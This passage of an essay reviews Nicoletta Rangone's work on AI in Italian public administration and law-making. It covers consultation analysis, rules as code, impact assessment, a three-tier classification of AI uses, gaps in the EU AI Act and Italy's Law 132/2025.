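The system partly addresses Rangone's worry about discarded comments. It records the passages it skips so that an official can check them. Its filter for poor-quality text applies only to attached documents, so it cannot drop a citizen's misspelt web comment. Organisations face a greater risk of having text dropped, because the filter handles tables and itemised recommendations badly.

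It does less to address merged views. An official can compare the original labels with the merged ones and read the quotations behind each. But the labels name topics rather than positions, so supporters and opponents of age verification appear under the same heading. In the invented example above, all 28 respondents would count only as having raised identity checks.

The system has no step for detecting duplicate or machine-written comments, and its dashboard ranks topics by the number of submissions, so a campaign could push its concern up the list. Rangone hoped AI might translate citizens' comments into technical language, but the system does not do this because the researchers ruled out paraphrase.

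Bertaglia and colleagues checked the quotations against the responses and found that 99.1 per cent matched, while roughly 190 did not. This check tested only whether the quotations were copied accurately. They have not yet systematically evaluated whether the model chose the right topics.

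## Artificial intelligence in the making of laws

Rangone began studying artificial intelligence when she, Edoardo Chiti and Barbara Marchetti coordinated a research group that surveyed how Italian public bodies were using it. In *Intelligenza artificiale e pubbliche amministrazioni*, Rangone (2022) drew on this research to ask whether the usual protections of administrative law still work when software helps to prepare a decision.

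One of her cases is the Bank of Italy, which sorts customers' complaints with machine learning, software that works out its own criteria from data. Sorting doesn't decide a complaint, but complaints can reveal the need for an investigation or a new rule, so bad sorting leaves the bank less well informed. A 2022 regulation requires the bank to tell complainants and the firms concerned about the software, provides for human supervision and rules out automated decisions. Rangone found no other Italian body as open about its use of AI. For other bodies, she found signs of AI use in press reports, circulars and, in one case, a decision of the privacy authority.

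Lombardy, Campania and the province of Trento experimented with software that helps choose which firms to inspect. Even a minor irregularity enters a firm's risk profile and can lead to further inspections. A firm that doesn't know about the profile cannot correct a mistake in it. Italy's highest administrative court had already ruled that people must be able to find out how an algorithm works, and that a human must take part in decisions involving discretion. Rangone objects that, in practice, people don't ask to see the source code of a program they have never heard of.

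She therefore wants a general law on AI in public decisions, which each body would adapt to its own work. Each body would publish a simple account of its AI systems and a detailed one covering their data, logic and risks. Helsinki's public register is her model. A body that used AI in a decision would explain in its official reasons at what stage, why and on what data it did so. Each body would also audit its systems, record their errors and periodically reconsider whether to keep using them.

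Drawing on her work on behaviour, Rangone doubts that human review, the usual remedy for bad software, is enough. Some officials may accept whatever the computer suggests, which psychologists call automation bias. Others may reject its advice out of distrust, or follow it only when it confirms what they already think. She proposes empowering officials, much as she and Di Porto had proposed for citizens. Officials would be taught about these biases and would have to state which data led to a decision. The studies of automation bias she singles out come from aircraft cockpits and medicine, and she accepts that nobody can yet say in general how far such biases affect officials.

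In December 2022 she turned to rule-making in an essay for The Regulatory Review, *A Regulatory Reboot Cannot Neglect Artificial Intelligence*. The OECD's latest survey of regulatory policy had covered AI in risk-based regulation but only partly covered its uses and risks in rule-making, and she asked the organisation for recommendations. The OECD has since addressed the subject in *AI in regulatory design and delivery*, which presents AI as a way to move from "regulate-and-forget" to "adapt-and-learn".

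### Drafting and rules as code

In *Artificial intelligence challenging core state functions*, Rangone (2023) examined AI at every stage of the life cycle of rules. She treated AI as both a new tool for effective law and a threat to it.

Rangone distinguishes AI from ordinary digital tools for drafting laws, such as SOLON, which applies 254 drafting guidelines of the Flemish government. Language models can go further, turning legal jargon into plain language or producing a first draft. Software can also flood a parliament with amendments by making tiny changes to a single one. Rangone and Megale report in their 2024 chapter that two Italian senators once presented 82 million algorithm-generated amendments. The Senate has since experimented with software that groups near-identical amendments.

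In 2023 Rangone, relying on a 2022 conference paper about legislative drafting, expected AI drafts to be rough and to contain fundamental flaws. Models have improved greatly since then, and *Avenues et défis de l'IA dans la procédure législative* (Citino, 2026) discusses agents that could draft major parts of statutes. Rangone also had an objection that applies however good the drafts are. A drafter weighs different solutions while writing, so a model that chooses between them may make political choices that belong to elected representatives.

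"Rules as code" means writing a rule in two versions, one in legal language and one that a computer can apply. Rangone gives the example of an age limit for pilots. A program needs only the limit and a pilot's date of birth to refuse a licence, and anyone can trace how it reached the result. But the limit may exclude some of the most experienced pilots. She suggests that AI could instead assess each pilot's risk when the licence comes up for renewal, which would serve the rule's aim of safe flights more precisely. However, pilots could not plan around a risk score as they can around an age limit, and they would find the score much harder to challenge.

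Coded rules also let officials test a change before adopting it. If a government promises that a tax reform will raise nobody's taxes, a computer can generate thousands of hypothetical households, calculate their tax under the old and new rules, and flag any that would pay more. In her part of the 2024 chapter, Rangone cites LexImpact, a tool the French National Assembly uses to analyse the effects of amendments to tax law.

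Translating a rule into code can distort it, however, because a term such as "good faith" has no exact equivalent there. Once a program applies the rule automatically, whoever writes the code may decide questions that officials used to decide, without the public having any say. In 2022 Rangone wanted authorities to publish the code and let those affected take part while it is being written. In 2023 she recommended coding only selected rules, since the work takes more time than most legislatures have.

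### Impact assessment and the review of existing rules

AI could help with impact assessment, which Rangone now scrutinises as a member of NUVIR, by finding relevant studies, searching official statistics and showing whether an option clashes with existing law. By 2024 a few governments were trying this. Germany's Federal Statistical Office was developing software to pick out the paragraphs of a draft law that would change compliance costs, using a database of costs going back to 2012. Portugal tested a system that finds reporting duties in legal texts so that officials can estimate their cost with the Standard Cost Model. In 2023 Rangone had doubted that this task needed AI, because people could identify the duties themselves and work out the cost with a calculator.

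She does not expect AI to replace the people who carry out assessments. AI relies mainly on historical data, so it can overlook new firms and new risks, and it may find a correlation where an assessment needs a cause. People also have to make many judgements that are not technical, such as how much human life or clean air is worth, or whether to protect jobs even if that reduces competition.

AI could search existing regulations for outdated provisions, wrong cross-references and overlaps much faster than people can. It would also help with the long-standing problem that officials often review rules they promoted themselves. But Rangone warns about programs that count obligations and miss the provisions that lift or limit them.

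Suppose one article of a law requires every employer to file a safety report each year. Under another, firms with fewer than ten workers "must file only after an accident". A program that counts the word "must" finds two obligations, and may recommend deleting the article on small firms to reduce the burden. This would force small firms to file every year.

The program's designer, or the authority that commissions it, also decides what counts as a burden, and may favour or oppose deregulation. Consultation can correct this bias in an ordinary review, but Rangone is concerned that reviews by software usually take place without consultation.

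### Why AI should only support the rule-maker

Rangone concludes that AI should help rule-makers and leave the decisions to them. In her view, software that in effect dictates a rule, or restricts people's right to be heard, undermines the rule's legitimacy. Because reviewers may defer to the computer, she wants lawyers and computer scientists to build the division of labour between people and software into the system from the start. For example, a program that finds two overlapping rules would only report the overlap. Rules seldom overlap completely, so a person must judge what a repeal would remove.

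She also called for national legislation, since neither existing EU law nor the drafts then under discussion dealt specifically with AI in rule-making. The legislation would authorise the use of AI and set common principles, including human involvement, transparency and security. Regulators would adapt these principles to their tasks, while parliaments would write their own rules to suit their more political and flexible procedures. Minimum terms for suppliers would stop a private company from gaining rule-making power through the software it sells.

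The same legislation would encourage gradual experiments, because some uses were much more mature than others. Rangone thought AI most promising in the short term for drafting, consultation and the review of existing rules. A government could begin rules as code with a single field, such as tax. It would simplify the existing rules, translate them into code and then test proposed amendments. The plan is cautious, but Rangone names no error rate or other result that should lead a government to abandon an experiment.

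### Core, quasi-core and ancillary uses

Rangone and Megale sorted the uses of AI in law-making into three classes in a 2024 chapter, and revised the classes in *Risks Without Rights?* (2025). Megale wrote the part of the chapter that introduced the classes. Rangone wrote the revised classification and the conclusions of the 2025 article, and Megale wrote the rest of the article.

Core uses are part of the decision itself, as when AI writes all or part of a law. In the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, the council approved an ordinance without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. Tools that look for rules to repeal or that analyse consultations are also core uses. For all of these, Rangone asks for oversight by experts from different fields, transparency, explainability and the use of public datasets. She also prefers open-source software, which other authorities can reuse.

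Quasi-core uses lie on the border between making a decision and supporting the people who make it. Rangone's examples are impact assessment and the grouping of similar amendments. Like consultation replies, amendments with similar wording can have opposite aims, so members could overlook one that software has grouped with others. In her conclusions, she says that transparency and public datasets should be enough for this class. That list looks too short, because earlier in the article she calls the human role "key" for quasi-core uses too.

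Ancillary uses do not affect the decision. The Estonian parliament, for instance, uses speech recognition to produce its verbatim records. Rangone thinks a public register of such uses could be enough.

The boundaries between these categories are not always firm. Translation was classed as quasi-core in 2024, when Megale warned that nuances of language could lead to conflicting interpretations, but as ancillary in 2025. The earlier label seems better for EU legislation, since every official language version has equal legal force. The 2025 scheme also classes as ancillary a French system that summarises legislative proposals for meetings between ministries, although a busy minister may read only the summary. However, Rangone says that classification should depend on a case-by-case assessment of risk.

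The 2025 article also overstates how common AI drafting was, because it counts the amendment tools of the European Parliament and the British parliaments as AI. In 2023 Rangone had described the same tools as ordinary digitalisation.

### The gap in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 imposes its main duties, including risk management, record-keeping, good training data and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. Rangone and Megale argue that law-making is missing from Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, and the text of the Act supports them. The nearest heading, "administration of justice and democratic processes", covers systems that assist courts and those meant to influence elections, referendums or voting, but not a ministry's drafting tool. Rules as code can still fall under the Act when a program decides who receives essential public benefits, because the list includes that use.

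The European Commission can amend the list through a delegated act, which avoids the full legislative procedure. But Article 7 lets it add uses only in areas already on the list, and only if they pose at least as great a risk as the uses already listed. Adding a new area would therefore require the European Parliament and the Council to amend the Act. Megale doubts that drafting a law is a "democratic process" under the Act, where the term seems to mean voting and participation. In 2024 he had called broadening the heading a "simple way" to provide the missing guarantees.

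Megale's reading of the rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, is less convincing. He writes that a public authority building on a powerful one would have the same duties as its developer, but Article 55 places those duties on the model's provider, so they would normally stay with a company such as OpenAI. He also suggests that a parliament's own model might escape the rules because the parliament does not put it on the market. But recital 97, which he cites, also treats a model as marketed once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. It exempts purely internal processes that do not affect people's rights, and it is uncertain whether drafting laws would qualify. The gap is therefore wider than he suggests for ministries that use a company's model, and may be narrower for parliaments that train their own.

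The Act also requires disclosure when AI generates text that informs the public on matters of public interest. This duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Even if published laws count as such text, most would probably be exempt, since officials and members of parliament examine them first. Rangone considers this kind of human review inadequate.

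Rangone argues that debates, votes and scrutiny bodies do not sufficiently protect law-making, because the people involved are subject to automation and confirmation bias and public bodies are seldom open about their use of AI. The Porto Alegre case supports her point about openness, though it does not show that the ordinance was bad. Labelling AI used in law-making as high-risk would also raise a constitutional difficulty, because the authorities that enforce the Act could end up supervising a parliament's internal work.

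Rangone and Megale favour Commission guidelines on unclear terms instead of a new Act. They also favour codes of conduct in which developers and users of AI voluntarily accept some or all of the high-risk duties. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, a worldwide organisation of parliaments that has already published guidelines on AI, could write a code for legislatures. National rules are their second choice because such rules would vary between countries. This is a change for Rangone, who called national legislation necessary in 2023. A code is easier to obtain than a law, but a government that relies on AI to legislate quickly has little reason to sign one.

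### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Italy chose to legislate nationally with Law 132/2025, which Verfassungsblog's *Italy's Constitutional Gamble* (2025) describes as the first comprehensive national law to complement the AI Act. The article asks whether the law will cause the fragmentation that the Act was meant to prevent. Galetta and D'Ancona (2026), in *Italy*, explain that under Article 14 of the Italian law, public administrations are to use AI to become more efficient, while ensuring that the people concerned know how it works and that its use is traceable.

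This meets part of what Rangone had requested in 2022. It probably covers a ministry that uses AI for an impact assessment, but Parliament is not ordinarily a "public administration". Galetta and D'Ancona list defence, health and the courts as special fields, but not law-making. For the courts, Article 15 reserves the interpretation of law and the assessment of evidence to judges. It limits AI to organising services, simplifying judicial work and "ancillary administrative activities", the phrase that Rangone and Megale had borrowed from the AI Act. A similar article for Parliament would close much of the gap in Italy.

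The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay does not affect drafting tools, which never had these duties, but it could weaken the proposed codes of conduct, because they would borrow duties that nobody yet has to follow. In March 2026, Bruegel's *Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (2026) described the Commission's plan as a weakening of users' rights. Given this move toward deregulation, the EU seems unlikely to add law-making to the list of high-risk uses soon.

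Rangone published *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation*, another essay for The Regulatory Review, that month. She describes the EU's approach as a "rights-driven" model that constrains large technology companies and strengthens users and smaller firms, and acknowledges that it faces strong criticism.

Meanwhile, the use of AI in drafting has grown. In 2020 only 10 per cent of parliaments reported using AI tools, according to figures in the 2024 chapter. By 2024 the Commission was using text mining to help draft "non-sensitive content". Researchers were also testing ways for its drafting software, LEOS, to suggest definitions and references to other laws. Citino, who has mapped the AI tools in Italy's Chamber of Deputies, shares Rangone's preference for a cautious approach within a legal framework.

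Conzutti (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Parliamentary Democracy*, emphasizes a benefit that Rangone discusses less, which is that AI could strengthen parliament against the government. This matters in Italy, where most bills reach Parliament without their impact documents. With AI, members could examine a bill's likely effects themselves instead of waiting for the ministry's account.
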